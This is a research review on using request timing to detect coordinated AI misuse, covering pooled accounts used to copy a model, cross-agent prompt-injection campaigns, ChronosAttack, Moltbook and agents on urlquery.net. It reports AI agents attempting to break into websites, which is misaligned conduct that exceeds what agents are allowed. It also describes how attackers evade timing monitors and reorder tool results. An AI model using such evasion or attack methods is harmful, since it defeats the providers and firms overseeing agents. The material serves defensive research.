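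A fairly good AUC can still produce many wrong accusations. With the least-busy router, the AUC was 0.76, but seven of every ten top-ranked keys belonged to somebody else. Even with the shuffle, more than a quarter did. Replacing half of the seed with innocent accounts lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.15.

A few seed accounts are little help in finding the rest of a pool that uses a shared counter, even though the counter leaves the clearest pattern of all. Each key correlates mainly with its neighbours on the counter's ring, so scattered seeds reveal little about keys far from them. The search failed completely on a pool of six AI agents that each kept one key for a whole task and paused to use tools. The classifier recognised their turn-taking when it had the whole pool, but the ranking from a seed account was no better than chance. This is probably because an agent seldom moves from one key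 to another, so the log contains few moves that connect the keys. Several of the documented campaigns sought to copy Claude's skills as an agent, and a laboratory that does so by running agents on long tasks might leave this kind of traffic.

With only ten minutes of data, the method reached an AUC of 0.86 for the shuffle and 0.98 for the company, so a provider could look for the other accounts in a pool before it bans the first ones and alerts the attacker.

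### Three hours of production traffic

Real users may be harder to distinguish from a campaign than simulated ones. Khilar's first test on real users, which used WildChat conversations, was inconclusive. Over six hours, random groups of users had an average R of 0.98, close to the ideal value of 1. Over one hour, about 30% of groups fell below 0.85, low enough to resemble turn-taking, though the start times were estimates.

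Better data came from Chutes, a platform that runs open models for its customers. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, released the platform's log for the year to April 2026. It covers 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users and records each request's start time, end time and anonymous user ID. Nixon and colleagues suspect that some of the heaviest users are proxy services, model routers or automated applications, so the log probably contains real dispatchers.

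Khilar took three one-hour samples with a total of 2.2 million requests, each with between 1,611 and 3,069 accounts that sent at least ten requests. Khilar recorded most of the predictions before downloading any data, used one hour for development, and added three more predictions. He then finalized the code and ran it once on each of the other two hours. Since nobody knows whether the log contains any campaigns, Khilar added eleven simulated pools to each hour, using that hour's real answer lengths.

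The classifier gave ten of the eleven pools the expected label in every hour. The exception was a sticky pool that kept each key for 60 seconds, which the classifier labelled a shuffle. The classifier left at least 96% of random groups of real accounts unflagged. Expansion from a 20% seed worked as well as on the test server, with an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00 after 20 minutes for shuffling, hashing, hedging and the company's pool. This is good evidence that real background traffic doesn't hide the signal. It is weaker evidence about real attackers, because the simulated pools behaved as Khilar programmed them to.

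The log also contained two real relays. In the development hour, a search of all 3,014 accounts found 46 that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. Random assignment would have produced a wider range, from roughly 157 to 217. A shared counter that cycles through a list of accounts gives each one the same number of requests, plus or minus one, and these 46 had each started between 189 and 192. The classifier, which Khilar had never adjusted to real data, independently labelled the group a relay with a shared counter.

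The second relay had 56 accounts with 167 to 175 completed requests each. The planned search missed it, and Khilar found it only by later searching the busier accounts separately. In both cases, the closely matched request counts are nearly as strong evidence of a link as the timing. A provider could probably have noticed 46 accounts using the same model with the same hourly total without calculating any correlations.

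In another group in the log, sixteen accounts sent exactly 273 requests each, all at the same times, and each account used a different model. Someone was most likely sending the same questions to many models to compare them, which is harmless. Khilar doesn't know who ran any of these groups and doesn't claim that the relays were abusive, since an open platform may allow this kind of account sharing.

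### Searching without a suspect

The search that found the first relay had no seed and looked for rings among all accounts at once. It was the least reliable part of the study, and it failed to find the simulated ring among all accounts in any of the three hours.

The difficulty is the same one that affects any comparison of millions of pairs. Unrelated accounts have small correlations by chance, and in a table of N accounts these add up to a background that grows with √N. Watching for longer reduces the background. Khilar estimates the time needed to find a ring as

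time = κ² · N · τ / θ²

where θ is the strength of the ring, τ is how long an account's activity stays correlated with itself, and κ is a correction for the unevenness of real accounts. In simulations κ was 1.9. On Chutes it was about 3.2, which makes the search take 2.8 times as long.

With the higher value, the formula fits the first relay well. For θ = 6.80, τ = 5.3 seconds and 3,014 accounts, it gives 59 minutes, and the search recovered the whole relay at 60. For the second relay it gives 102 minutes, which explains why one hour was too short. Restricting the search to 867 heavy accounts lowers the predicted time to 29 minutes, but the search needed about an hour. Khilar made these comparisons after the fact, but had set κ using a simulated ring, not the relays.

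A large provider has far more accounts than this. By the same formula, finding a relay as strong as the first one among 100,000 active accounts would take about 33 hours. The simulated rings were much weaker (θ was about 2.7). Because the time depends on the square of θ, finding one of them would take more than six times as long.

A second method for searching the whole site links two accounts if requests on one often start just after answers end on the other. It did even worse on real traffic because the largest accounts on Chutes finish a request every few milliseconds. Almost any request starts just after one of theirs ends, so the method linked unrelated accounts to each other through these large accounts.

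Across all the experiments, Khilar wrote down 68 predictions in advance, and 52 held. Nine of the 16 failures were about searches of the whole site. Publishing the failed predictions makes the successes more credible, but some of the predictions were easy. For example, two of the successes were predictions that the blind search would find almost nothing within an hour.

### How the tests compare with real campaigns

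Khilar, an independent researcher working alone, wrote the detectors, the simulated campaigns and the simulated users. The code and the request logs from the live runs are public, so others can check the calculations, but not whether real attackers use the same dispatchers in the same way. Anthropic's mention of load balancing suggests that some do. An attacker who knows about the method can avoid it by pinning each worker to its own key, though how much this hinders the attack depends on the quotas.

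Some of the documented campaigns would be hard to find even if the attackers didn't try to hide their timing. Khilar's Chutes tests left out accounts with fewer than ten requests an hour. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 35 an hour on the busiest day, so they would have qualified. Moonshot's averaged fewer than six a day, so most would have been excluded unless each was active for only a short time. Moonshot was also relaying its own customers' requests in an open loop. Such a relay shows no turn-taking and leaves a ring only if it goes through its accounts in order.

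All these results concern attacks on the company that serves the model, which sees campaigns that last for days. An attacker targeting a firm's deployed agents may send only a few messages, not enough to keep a pool of workers busy.

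## Can timing link prompt injections aimed at different agents?

There is no evidence yet that timing can link prompt injections aimed at different agents. In the main study of the question, Park and colleagues linked attack sessions fairly well by the agents' tool use and the wording of the prompts, but adding timing did not improve the results. However, they measured only the pace of events within each session. No published study seems to have tested whether a monitor could link injections because they reach several agents at about the same time.

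### One attacker, several unconnected agents

Khilar could link accounts because they shared a pool of workers and sent thousands of requests. Park and colleagues assume that the monitor has much less to go on. In their threat model, one outsider attacks several agents that independent teams run inside the same organisation, and five conditions hold:

- All sessions in a campaign come from the same outsider.
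- Each injection arrives separately, so no agent passes it on to another.
- The agents share no messages, memory or execution records.
- The sessions arrive at different times, with unrelated work in between.
- A proxy in front of all the agents records prompts, tool calls and times.

These conditions rule out detectors that follow an attack from one agent to the next. One such detector, MAScope, scored an AUC of 0.50 because there were no connections for it to follow.

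No public dataset met all five conditions, so Park and colleagues built one, SCD-v1, with 2,000 sessions. Of these, 70% are ordinary work adapted from two existing agent benchmarks, 15% are isolated injections, and 15% belong to campaigns. The attacks come from 36 invented attackers, each with a type of goal, a writing style, preferred tools and a timing setting. Twelve carry out the isolated attacks, and the other 24 run campaigns that average 12.5 sessions each. Language models, mainly GPT-5.5, generated the text.

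### Three kinds of fingerprint

The linking method, A²FV (Asynchronous Attribution Fingerprint Vectors), describes each session with three lists of numbers. The first covers tool use. It counts the tools the agent called, singly and in sequences of two or three, and records whether each call succeeded and which tool followed a failure. The second covers writing style by counting strings of three to five characters in the prompt. The third covers timing, including the session's length, the average and spread of the gaps between tool calls, and a test of whether the gaps fall into separate clusters.

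To compare two sessions, A²FV calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. It then combines the three results:

score = 0.6 × tool use + 0.0 × timing + 0.4 × writing style

Park and colleagues tried every combination of weights in steps of 0.1 and kept the one that grouped the sessions most accurately. They repeated this for eight different numbers of groups, and timing got a weight of zero every time.

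| Features | AUC for linking two sessions |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.78 |
| Writing style | 0.71 |
| Timing | 0.56 |
| Tool use and writing style, equal weights | 0.83 |
| Tool use and timing, equal weights | 0.70 |
| Writing style and timing, equal weights | 0.62 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.73 |
| Final weights (0.6, 0, 0.4) | 0.82 |

Adding timing to any of the other features lowered the AUC. Equal weighting may exaggerate the drop, because timing similarity can range from −1 to 1 while the other two mostly stay between 0 and 1, which gives timing noise more influence on the total. But the search also tried a weight of 0.1 for timing, and a weight of zero still did better.

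Existing tools did far worse than A²FV. Comparing sessions by the danger scores that ordinary injection detectors gave them produced an AUC of only 0.52. Language models asked to group the sessions scored about 0.50, because they could read only 50 sessions at a time and most campaigns were spread over many batches.

Even an AUC of 0.82 leaves an analyst with many false leads. When Park and colleagues ranked all 1,999,000 pairs of sessions, including ordinary work, only five of the top 100 came from the same campaign. That is far better than chance, which would give about one in 1,157. Because most of the top pairs were still false leads, Park and colleagues recommend using A²FV only on sessions that another detector has already flagged, to help analysts decide what to review together.

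The result also depends partly on how the benchmark assigns writing styles. In a further test, each attacker used two styles and several attackers shared each style. The hardest comparison was between sessions by one attacker in different styles and sessions by different attackers in the same style. Here, writing style alone scored 0.27, which is worse than guessing, and the combined score fell to 0.60. Tool use alone scored 0.69. Timing scored 0.58, which was higher than writing style this time but not much better than guessing.

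### Why the pace of tool calls reveals so little

An attacker who plants an instruction has little control over what happens once the firm's own agent reads it. The gaps between the agent's tool calls depend mostly on how fast its model generates text and how fast the tools respond. Two victims of one attacker may therefore show quite different timing, while two unrelated sessions on the same agent may look alike. Park and colleagues also ran 120 sessions on agents built with LangGraph, a common toolkit, so that the delays came from running software, and timing alone scored 0.52 in those sessions.

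The sessions are also short, averaging about seven events in SCD-v1, so most of the timing statistics are computed from only a few gaps between events. Some features in the timing list, such as the number of tool calls and the amount of data returned, don't measure time, and they may account for part of the 0.56.

That figure also depends on the timing settings that the data-generating program gave each attacker. If the designers had made these settings more distinct, timing would have scored higher. CSTM-Bench has the same weakness.

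Most importantly, A²FV never uses the time at which each session arrived, although the log contains it. The benchmark also separates a campaign's sessions in time by design, so it could not have shown whether simultaneous arrivals help link sessions. The study is good evidence that the pace of tool calls is a poor fingerprint, but it doesn't test bursts or synchrony between agents. Park and colleagues suggest that real logs, with queues, retries and overlapping sessions, might contain timing evidence that their benchmark lacks, but say that future work has to demonstrate it.

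The proxy also occasionally offered a tool under a second name to provoke a reaction that would reveal an attacker. An agent that checks its list of tools should handle the change without trouble, but an attacker's script might stall or retry. This slightly improved the grouping of disguised sessions but did not improve grouping based on timing alone.

### Disguised sessions

Each of the 24 campaign attackers appears in three versions. The first has no disguise, the second uses one of three disguises (paraphrased prompts, reordered tool calls or random delays), and the third uses all three. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.816 for the first two versions and 0.807 for the third. The score for grouping sessions into complete campaigns, where 1 is perfect, fell more, from 0.295 to 0.237.

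In a separate test with 800 sessions, the simulated attacker knew which features A²FV uses but couldn't see its scores. The attacker paraphrased the prompts, shuffled the tool calls and added delays of up to 30 seconds, which lowered the AUC from 0.85 to 0.83. In an earlier internal run, heavier paraphrasing and decoy tool calls had lowered it to 0.68. Park and colleagues mention that figure but base their conclusions on the smaller drop, which others can reproduce from the published files. They did not test an attacker who can see the scores and adjust to them.

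These tests don't show how well an attacker can hide timing, because timing has a weight of zero in the final score. Neither random delays nor deleting every timestamp can change that score. But removing the prompts lowers the AUC from 0.82 to 0.78, and removing half of the tool events lowers it to 0.76.

### Alarms that coincide

A monitor could test for synchrony by checking whether different agents raise alarms at about the same time. Suppose that three agents each raise n₁, n₂ and n₃ false alarms at random during a day of length T. The expected number of times that one alarm from each falls within the same short window w is about

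3 · n₁ · n₂ · n₃ · (w/T)²

If each agent raises five false alarms in an eight-hour day, three will fall within the same ten minutes about once in six working days, which is rare enough for an analyst to investigate each case easily. If an attacker sent three variants of an injection within ten minutes, as in the stolen SSH key example, the cluster would be worth noticing even though each alarm looked minor.

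This becomes harder in a larger firm. Twenty agents can form 1,140 groups of three, and chance would produce more than 180 such coincidences a day. The monitor would have to require alarms from more agents, or some similarity between the alarms. Fingerprints of tool use and wording could help detect that similarity.

The method also requires the agents to read the injections soon after the attacker sends them. An injection usually takes effect soon after an agent reads it. *AgentSentry* (2026) examined attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, and found that most injected instructions could influence the agent's next step, while a minority took effect one or two turns later. The time of an alarm about a suspicious tool call is therefore a good estimate of when the agent read the instruction. But an agent may read an instruction on a web page weeks after the attacker posted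 it.

Email is more promising, because the mail server records when each message arrives, whether or not an agent has read it. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as people. Criminals now sell injection tools that would make it easier to send many such emails at once. A burst of similar emails to several agents' mailboxes could be a useful clue, although newsletters and automatic notices also arrive in bursts.

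No one appears to have documented a case of catching an injection campaign by its timing. In the cases reported so far, people found the hidden text itself.

### Attacks that spread among cooperating agents

Other researchers have used time to detect attacks inside a system of cooperating agents, where one injection may be enough because the agents pass its effects on through their messages, shared memory and tools. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cascade and describes a detector for it.

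After each turn (one round of interaction), CASPIAN estimates how strongly each agent influences every other. An agent counts as influencing another if its activity helps predict what the other does, beyond what the other's own past predicts. CASPIAN estimates this separately for messages, memory, tools and execution data, then combines the results in a table.

It then calculates the table's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. The gap between them is

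g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁

In normal work, one pattern dominates and g stays large. During a cascade, influence grows and the second pattern becomes nearly as strong as the first, so g shrinks. CASPIAN raises an alarm at once if the change is clear enough. Otherwise, it monitors the change for 1/g turns, rounded up, to see whether it lasts. At g = 0.25, that means four turns.

On 2,908 runs of four agent frameworks, CASPIAN reached an overall AUC of 0.91 and detected 74% of attacks within five turns. The time to detection and the waiting period are both measured in turns. Adjusting the waiting period to the gap worked slightly better than always waiting five turns, which gave an AUC of 0.89.

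The only measure of clock time is how long each agent took to respond. This is part of the execution data, which also include how much text the agent processed, whether it finished and whether there were errors. Removing all four kinds of data lowered the AUC only slightly, from 0.906 to 0.883. Venkatesh and colleagues did not measure the effect of response times alone.

In Venkatesh and colleagues' measurements of CASPIAN's running costs, turns took about 40% longer in successful attacks than in harmless runs. On one benchmark, an average turn took 12.8 seconds in harmless runs, 15.1 in failed attacks and 18.6 in successful ones. On the other, it took 21.4, 24.2 and 29.8 seconds. They attribute the increase to longer chains of interaction between the agents. Nobody has tested whether turn length could be used to detect attacks. These are averages, and a difficult but legitimate task would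 probably lengthen turns too.

### Bursts without a clock

Banks look for fraud partly by checking how many transactions a customer makes in a short time. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to agents. Its detector calculates 42 features of a session before each tool call and uses them to decide whether to allow, restrict or block the call. This takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 43 for detectors that use a small language model to analyse the text.

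The detector has no timestamps, so it counts turns instead of minutes. Its burst score is the share of the last three turns in which the agent used a high-risk tool. An agent that reads three sensitive files in three seconds gets the same score as one that reads them over three days.

Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 artificial sessions and held out 2,400, half of them attacks, for the final test. The detector stopped 92% of the attacks. In a separate comparison of features, the version with all 42 features stopped 94%. Removing the eleven borrowed from fraud detection reduced this to 76%, the largest drop for any group. But Yu and colleagues did not remove the burst score by itself, and the group also includes features such as whether an email recipient is new and the distance between a sensitive read and an external message.

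The benchmark also favours these features. One of its four attack types is a "staged burst", in which the agent reads several sensitive files in a row and then sends a message. Yu and colleagues designed the burst score to capture that pattern. A realistic test would need real sessions, including some in which users have good reasons to read several sensitive files in a row.

### Adding up weak evidence over a session

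*Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) tested whether the CUSUM method could detect an injection split into many weak instructions. A content detector scored each event in an agent's session, and a running sum showed whether the scores stayed unusually high.

When attacks were concentrated in part of a session, judging the session as a whole beat judging events separately by 0.092 (95% confidence interval 0.025 to 0.155). However, the running sum did no better than taking the highest score in the session, so the persistence of the weak signals added nothing measurable. The evidence is thin because the test included only three or four independent tasks. Corll concludes that accumulation can strengthen a signal that the content detector already picks up but cannot create one.

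This limit applies to adding up content scores. Arrival times are a separate source of evidence, so they could in principle link messages that a content detector scores as entirely normal.

### A language model trained on agents' logs

A model trained on timestamped logs might learn which kinds of timing are suspicious. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter security model on about 81,000 examples, including 35,000 artificial logs of agents at work. Its accuracy on a 70-question multiple-choice security test rose from 42.86% to 74.29%, but that test measures knowledge, not the ability to analyse logs.

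The trained model correctly labelled only nine of 30 agent logs, while labelling every log malicious would have got 15 right. It labelled nine of the 15 attacks malicious and the other six suspicious. It mislabelled all 15 harmless logs, ten as malicious and five as suspicious.

Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90% of which was about attacks. As a result, the model treated almost any series of steps as a threat, including a program that checked and recorded disk usage. A new prompt explained that most business workflows are harmless and gave an example, but the results were exactly the same.

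Del Rosario did not test the model without timestamps, so there is no way to tell whether it used them. Timing may not have helped, because the steps in the new prompt's two example logs follow at almost the same pace, and only the actions show which log is malicious. In the harmless log, an agent queries a database, creates a PDF two seconds later and emails it three seconds after that. In the malicious one, an agent reads a password file and sends it to an outside server three seconds later.

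### When the delay is the attack

Attackers can also manipulate timing. *ChronosAttack* (Moafi and Vashagh, 2026) describes an attack in which every tool result is authentic and the attacker only delays some of them. Many agents call several tools at once and read each result as soon as it arrives. An attacker who can slow down a tool can therefore influence the order in which the agent reads the results, and language models are often sensitive to order.

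In one test, an agent had to choose among three tree-planting programmes using four reports, on equity, heat, tree survival and cost. The model Qwen3 chose the programme favoured by the equity report in all 30 trials when that report came last, but never when it came first.

The effect varied between models and tasks. Moafi and Vashagh tested four models on four new tasks, using an order chosen in advance to favour a particular option. The model chose that option significantly more often in eight of the sixteen combinations. In three others, it already chose the option every time, so the rate could not rise. An order that worked on one model could fail on another or have the opposite effect. An attacker who could watch the agent's decisions and try different orders did better, and influenced a model that the original order had not.

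Moafi and Vashagh tested four defences, all of which prevent the attacker from choosing the order:

- The agent waits for all the results and reads them in a fixed order. This fixed order can itself favour one option, and with Gemini 3.6 Flash it did.
- The agent reads the results in a random order. Qwen3 still chose the attacker's option in 40% of trials, because about half of all possible orders led to it.
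- The agent decides many times, using different orders, and takes the majority choice. This needed 24 model calls per decision, and Qwen3 still chose the attacker's option 70% of the time.
- The agent summarises each result separately and then decides from the summaries, which it reads in a fixed order. This worked best and kept all four models close to or below the rate at which they chose the option without an attack.

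The last defence needed only five or six model calls per decision, compared with five for the unprotected agent. But it also changed some decisions when there was no attack, shifting Gemini's distribution of choices by 30 percentage points.

The experiments used tasks with no correct answer, so they show that an attacker can change a decision but not that the new decision is worse. Moafi and Vashagh also replayed tool results in different orders instead of delaying live tools, and it is unknown whether an attacker could cause the right delays in a real system.

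If someone carried out this attack, a filter that reads content would find nothing wrong, and timing might be the only evidence. A single delay would be hard to notice, since a fraction of a second was enough to change the order in the simulated schedules. A monitor would have a better chance of detecting the attack if it recorded the order in which tools usually finish and looked for a lasting change, although an overloaded server could also cause one.

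## What do bursts and regular rhythms mean when the senders are AI agents?

Detectors built for human platforms rely on the assumption that people act irregularly and programs don't, which is of little use where a program runs every account. The best-studied case is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in January 2026 and lets only AI agents post. One study of its traffic treated irregular timing as a sign of human influence, while another treated it as a sign of automation.

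### A forum whose members wake on a timer

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent available on its owner's computer. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent at set intervals. The agent then fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server, reads the feed, perhaps writes a comment or a post, and goes idle until the next heartbeat. Its owner can also tell it to post at any time.

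Researchers give different figures for how often the timer fires. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives a minimum of four hours between visits. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) quotes an instruction to visit every 30 minutes. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that the interval is configurable and that the platform nominally limited each agent to one post per half hour. The figures may come from different versions of Moltbook's instructions, which the platform changed six times in the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues observed.

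### Regular agents and prompted agents

Within days of the launch, agents on Moltbook had claimed to be conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity. Li wanted to know whether the agents had done this on their own or because their owners told them to. A heartbeat should space an agent's posts evenly, while an owner's requests should break the rhythm. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation (0 for perfectly regular timing, 1 for random timing) of the gaps between posts for all 9,838 authors with at least five posts in the first fourteen days. Li classed the 15.3% of authors below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1.0 as human-influenced, and left the other 29.9% undecided.

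An agent can fail this test without any human involvement. If it wakes exactly on time but posts at only a randomly chosen share p of its heartbeats, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). Posting at half of them gives 0.71, which falls in the undecided class, and the agent has to post at more than three-quarters of them to count as autonomous. If an agent posts exactly on the hour from nine in the morning to eight in the evening, and its owner's computer is off overnight, it has eleven gaps of one hour and one of thirteen. Its coefficient of variation is 1.66, so Li's method would class it as human-influenced.

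Authors can also score below 0.5 by chance. Five posts have only four gaps between them, and about 20% of authors who posted five times at random moments would score that low. With ten posts, about 3% would. Li doesn't report how many authors were close to the minimum number of posts, so it is unclear how much of the 15.3% is due to chance.

The coefficient of variation also does not measure the length of the gaps, so it cannot show that a regular author was following a four-hour heartbeat. Many can't have been, because the median author in the autonomous class posted 11.3 times a day and a four-hour timer wakes an agent only six times a day.

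Li found that none of six viral themes started with an author from the autonomous class, and concluded that humans were behind most of them. But only four of the six originators had posted often enough to classify. If timing had nothing to do with who started a theme, the chance that all four would fall outside a class with 15.3% of the authors is 0.847⁴, or about 51%, so the absence of autonomous originators is almost no evidence either way.

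### The shutdown as a test

Li had no list of agents known to be autonomous or prompted, so the study checked whether other signs of human influence agreed with the timing. Timing had no significant association with promotional language and similar features of the text, or with the type of Twitter account that owned the agent (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both). Li interprets this as proof that the three measure different things. That may be true, but it leaves the timing classes without support from the other two measures.

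The main test was therefore an outage. After a security breach at the end of January, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, and attributes this to owners who prompted their agents noticing the outage first. But Li also reports that the share of autonomous authors rose from 9.2% before to 47.9% in the three days after the restart, and says these agents resumed by themselves because they needed no reconfiguration. The two explanations can't both be right, because the agents either needed their owners to reconnect them or did not.

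The outage alone may have produced the first result. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for fourteen days, except during a 48-hour outage. It has 72 gaps of four hours and one of 48, which gives a coefficient of variation of 1.11. The one long gap puts this otherwise regular agent in the human-influenced class. Li discarded gaps of less than a second but describes no correction for the outage. The first accounts to return may have been established ones, whose records contained the long gap. The 47.9% comes from a window that starts after the restart, so the outage could not affect it.

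Other details add to the doubt. Li compares the 87.7% with an overall figure of 36.9%, although 54.8% of all classified authors were irregular. The outage supposedly lasted 44 hours, but its stated start and end are 68 hours apart. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found a spike in activity on February 1 and 2, when the site should have been down. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

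### Four accounts and a flood of comments

Li's evidence is better where it compares accounts. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those Li had collected up to February 5. Of their comments with a readable date, 99.8% were from that day. On 877 posts, at least two of the four accounts commented, a median of 12 seconds apart.

A short gap between comments proves little by itself on a forum of agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that when a post received any comments, the first arrived within a minute in about half of cases, so unrelated agents watching the same feed will often comment at nearly the same time. But these four accounts were slower, commenting about 12 minutes after a post appeared on average. If their delays had been independent and exponentially distributed with that average, the median gap between two accounts' comments would have been about eight minutes. This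 comparison is rough, because a few very long delays could inflate the average, but a 12-second gap fits Li's explanation that a script worked through the posts one by one and commented from each account in turn.

Comparing the text of the comments would not have exposed the flooding accounts. Li measured how similar comments were on a scale where 1 means the same content. Two comments by the same ordinary author scored 0.258 on average, but two by the same flooding account scored only 0.157, so the flooding accounts varied their comments more than ordinary authors did. Two comments by different flooding accounts scored 0.160, about the same as two by one flooding account. One shared text generator would produce this pattern, though Li says that several operators are also possible.

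Li selected these accounts because they had written the most comments, so finding them took only a count of comments per account, not timing data. The timing of their comments added evidence that they worked together.

The paper's abstract overstates that evidence by describing "sub-second coordination" among the four accounts. The body of the paper reports 12 seconds between accounts on the same post. The sub-second figures appear to describe the gaps between consecutive comments by the same account, which follow from the volume of comments. The busiest account wrote about 46,000 comments, an average of one every two seconds around the clock if nearly all of them fell on February 5.

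### Irregular because they are automated

Zerhoudi and colleagues, unlike Li, took irregular timing as a sign of automation. They collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, and examined the 100 most active agents that were still running near the end of that period. For 99 of the 100, the coefficient of variation was well above 0.7, so none of the 99 would count as autonomous under Li's cut-offs. But one of the 100 performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, and 26% of all the gaps were shorter than a second. People can't type that fast, so they attribute the irregularity to programs that act in batches and then wait.

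The two studies counted different events, which explains much of the conflict. Li used only posts, while Zerhoudi and colleagues combined posts and comments. Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes, writes one post and four comments ten seconds apart, and goes idle. The gaps between its posts are all equal, so their coefficient of variation is 0. With comments included, the gaps are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 1,760 seconds, and the coefficient of variation is 1.94. The same agent can thus look perfectly regular or extremely bursty depending on which events are counted, with no human involved. Autocorrelation would show the half-hour rhythm with or without the comments.

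Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested whether the gaps fit a Poisson process and decisively rejected that hypothesis. This result is weaker evidence of batching than the sub-second gaps, because they pooled the gaps of all 100 agents. If one agent acts at random once a second on average and another once an hour, each follows a Poisson process, but their pooled gaps contain far too many short and long ones to fit a single exponential curve.

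Agents outside Moltbook also commonly alternate between activity and silence. A model reasons about what to do, calls several tools, reads the results and reasons again. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) lists these "burst-and-pause" patterns among the behaviours that defenders may find in attack software built on agents. But a coding assistant fixing a bug works in the same loop, so the pattern would help a monitor recognise that a sender is an agent, but not whether it is attacking.

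The rhythm may even identify the agent. According to Lantern's summary of *Known By Their Actions* (2026), timing was the most useful kind of feature for telling AI agents apart as they used a web browser. The most informative measures were how much the gaps between actions varied, the average gap between clicks, and the delay before the first action. If each product has its own rhythm, however, thousands of unrelated customers will share it, and a monitor that links accounts by rhythm would link people who merely bought the same software.

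### Agents that hire people

Bursts also appear when agents hire humans. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people for tasks such as making a phone call or photographing a place. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers 303 job offers from about two weeks, 99 made through interfaces meant for software and 204 through the website. On the software interfaces, 41.8% of offers followed the previous one within a minute, compared with 16.7% on the website. The busiest account that connected as an agent posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds.

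Mehta and Deshkumar read these bursts as a sign of automation, and the difference between the two channels supports that reading. But the website offers also came in bursts. If people had posted 204 offers independently at a steady rate over the period, only about 1% would have followed another within a minute. A person can produce a burst by pasting in several job descriptions written in advance. The case for automation is stronger because the same accounts reused templates and some offers told workers to send results to an address that only a program on the poster's own computer could use.

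Some of the offers were requests for help with fraud, such as opening accounts in bulk, but one account that posted in bursts was apparently a coding assistant dividing up design and programming work. A burst on this marketplace suggests that one program is issuing a batch of tasks, whatever their purpose.

### Linking activity on urlquery.net

Investigators have used timing to link agents' activity on unrelated websites. The service urlquery.net opens any web address in an isolated browser and shows what the page does. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes tens of thousands of scans that apparently came from AI agents using the service to reach data they could not fetch directly. In three cases the agents also tried to break into the sites holding the data, apparently without success.

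Cable and colleagues, in an investigation published by the research organisation Transluce, attribute two of these attempts to a known swarm of agents. The swarm had edited public wikis, and OpenAI had confirmed that its models were responsible. The investigators base the link on "shared targets, tactics, and timing". They do not calculate how likely a match in timing would be by chance, and their most useful timing evidence is when activity stopped. Use of a technique that had appeared in thousands of scans since mid-April collapsed on the same day as activity on the wikis. The programmer Simon Willison says the wiki activity dropped to zero on June 22, and presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down.

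A shared stop is harder to explain as coincidence than a shared burst. Unrelated agents may all start work on a popular question in the same week, but their operators have no reason to stop them on the same day. If one website had blocked the agents, activity on the other would have continued. However, the wikis received another flurry of edits in early July, and Cable and colleagues found similar scans as late as September 16.

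They are less confident about bursts of scans in November 2025, which sought theme-park and Thai government statistics. The agents behind the later scans used the same sources, but the November scans were simpler, and there were no dated events elsewhere to match them against.

A second investigation shows that closeness in time can add little evidence when activity is heavy. *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* (Rowan H-J, 2026) describes scans of a United Nations trade database at 21:06 and 22:40 UTC on June 6, after which someone created a wiki page about the same data at 23:20. But agents scanned that database about 16,500 times in ten weeks, an average of once every six minutes, so a page created at almost any time might have followed a scan within 40 minutes. The page's link to the scans was convincing because the page listed the exact addresses that the scans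 had used. Network addresses confirmed the link, since 45 of the 54 behind that page and related activity had also been used for the earlier wiki edits.

Even when agents clearly have one operator, they may not be cooperating. In *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) traced a large group of agents on urlquery.net to Tencent's cloud platform. Many ran in parallel between September 28 and October 8 and seemed to receive the same inputs, but the investigators found no evidence that they collaborated. Agents that start from the same list of questions can act at the same time without communicating.

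### Rules that fail among agents

Irregular timing counts in an account's favour on a human platform, but it should not among agents, because an automated account can be irregular when it works in batches, skips heartbeats or runs on a laptop that someone closes at night.

Scheduled contact with a server, a warning sign of infected computers, is also much less useful as evidence with AI agents, because every ordinary Moltbook agent fetches its instructions on a schedule. A change to these shared instructions can also alter the behaviour of thousands of accounts at once. In mid-February, Moltbook's agents began producing almost 149,000 posts a day while their comments fell below 10,000, and after March 1 daily posts halved. Zerhoudi and colleagues trace both shifts to changes in the platform's instruction files. A detector that looks for accounts changing their rhythm together would have flagged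 much of the forum, although no attacker was involved.

Repeated coincidences are weaker evidence of coordination when agents post on timers. For the Twitter detector DeBot, a match that persisted over 40 posts was almost certainly not luck. But suppose that two unrelated agents each post every 30 minutes. The chance that their timers fire within five seconds of each other is 10/1,800, or 1 in 180. If they do, the agents will coincide at every post and reach 40 matches in 20 hours. Among 10,000 such agents, nearly 280,000 pairs would match this way. Real timers drift, which would end many of these matches, but a monitor still can't treat each new match as independent evidence.

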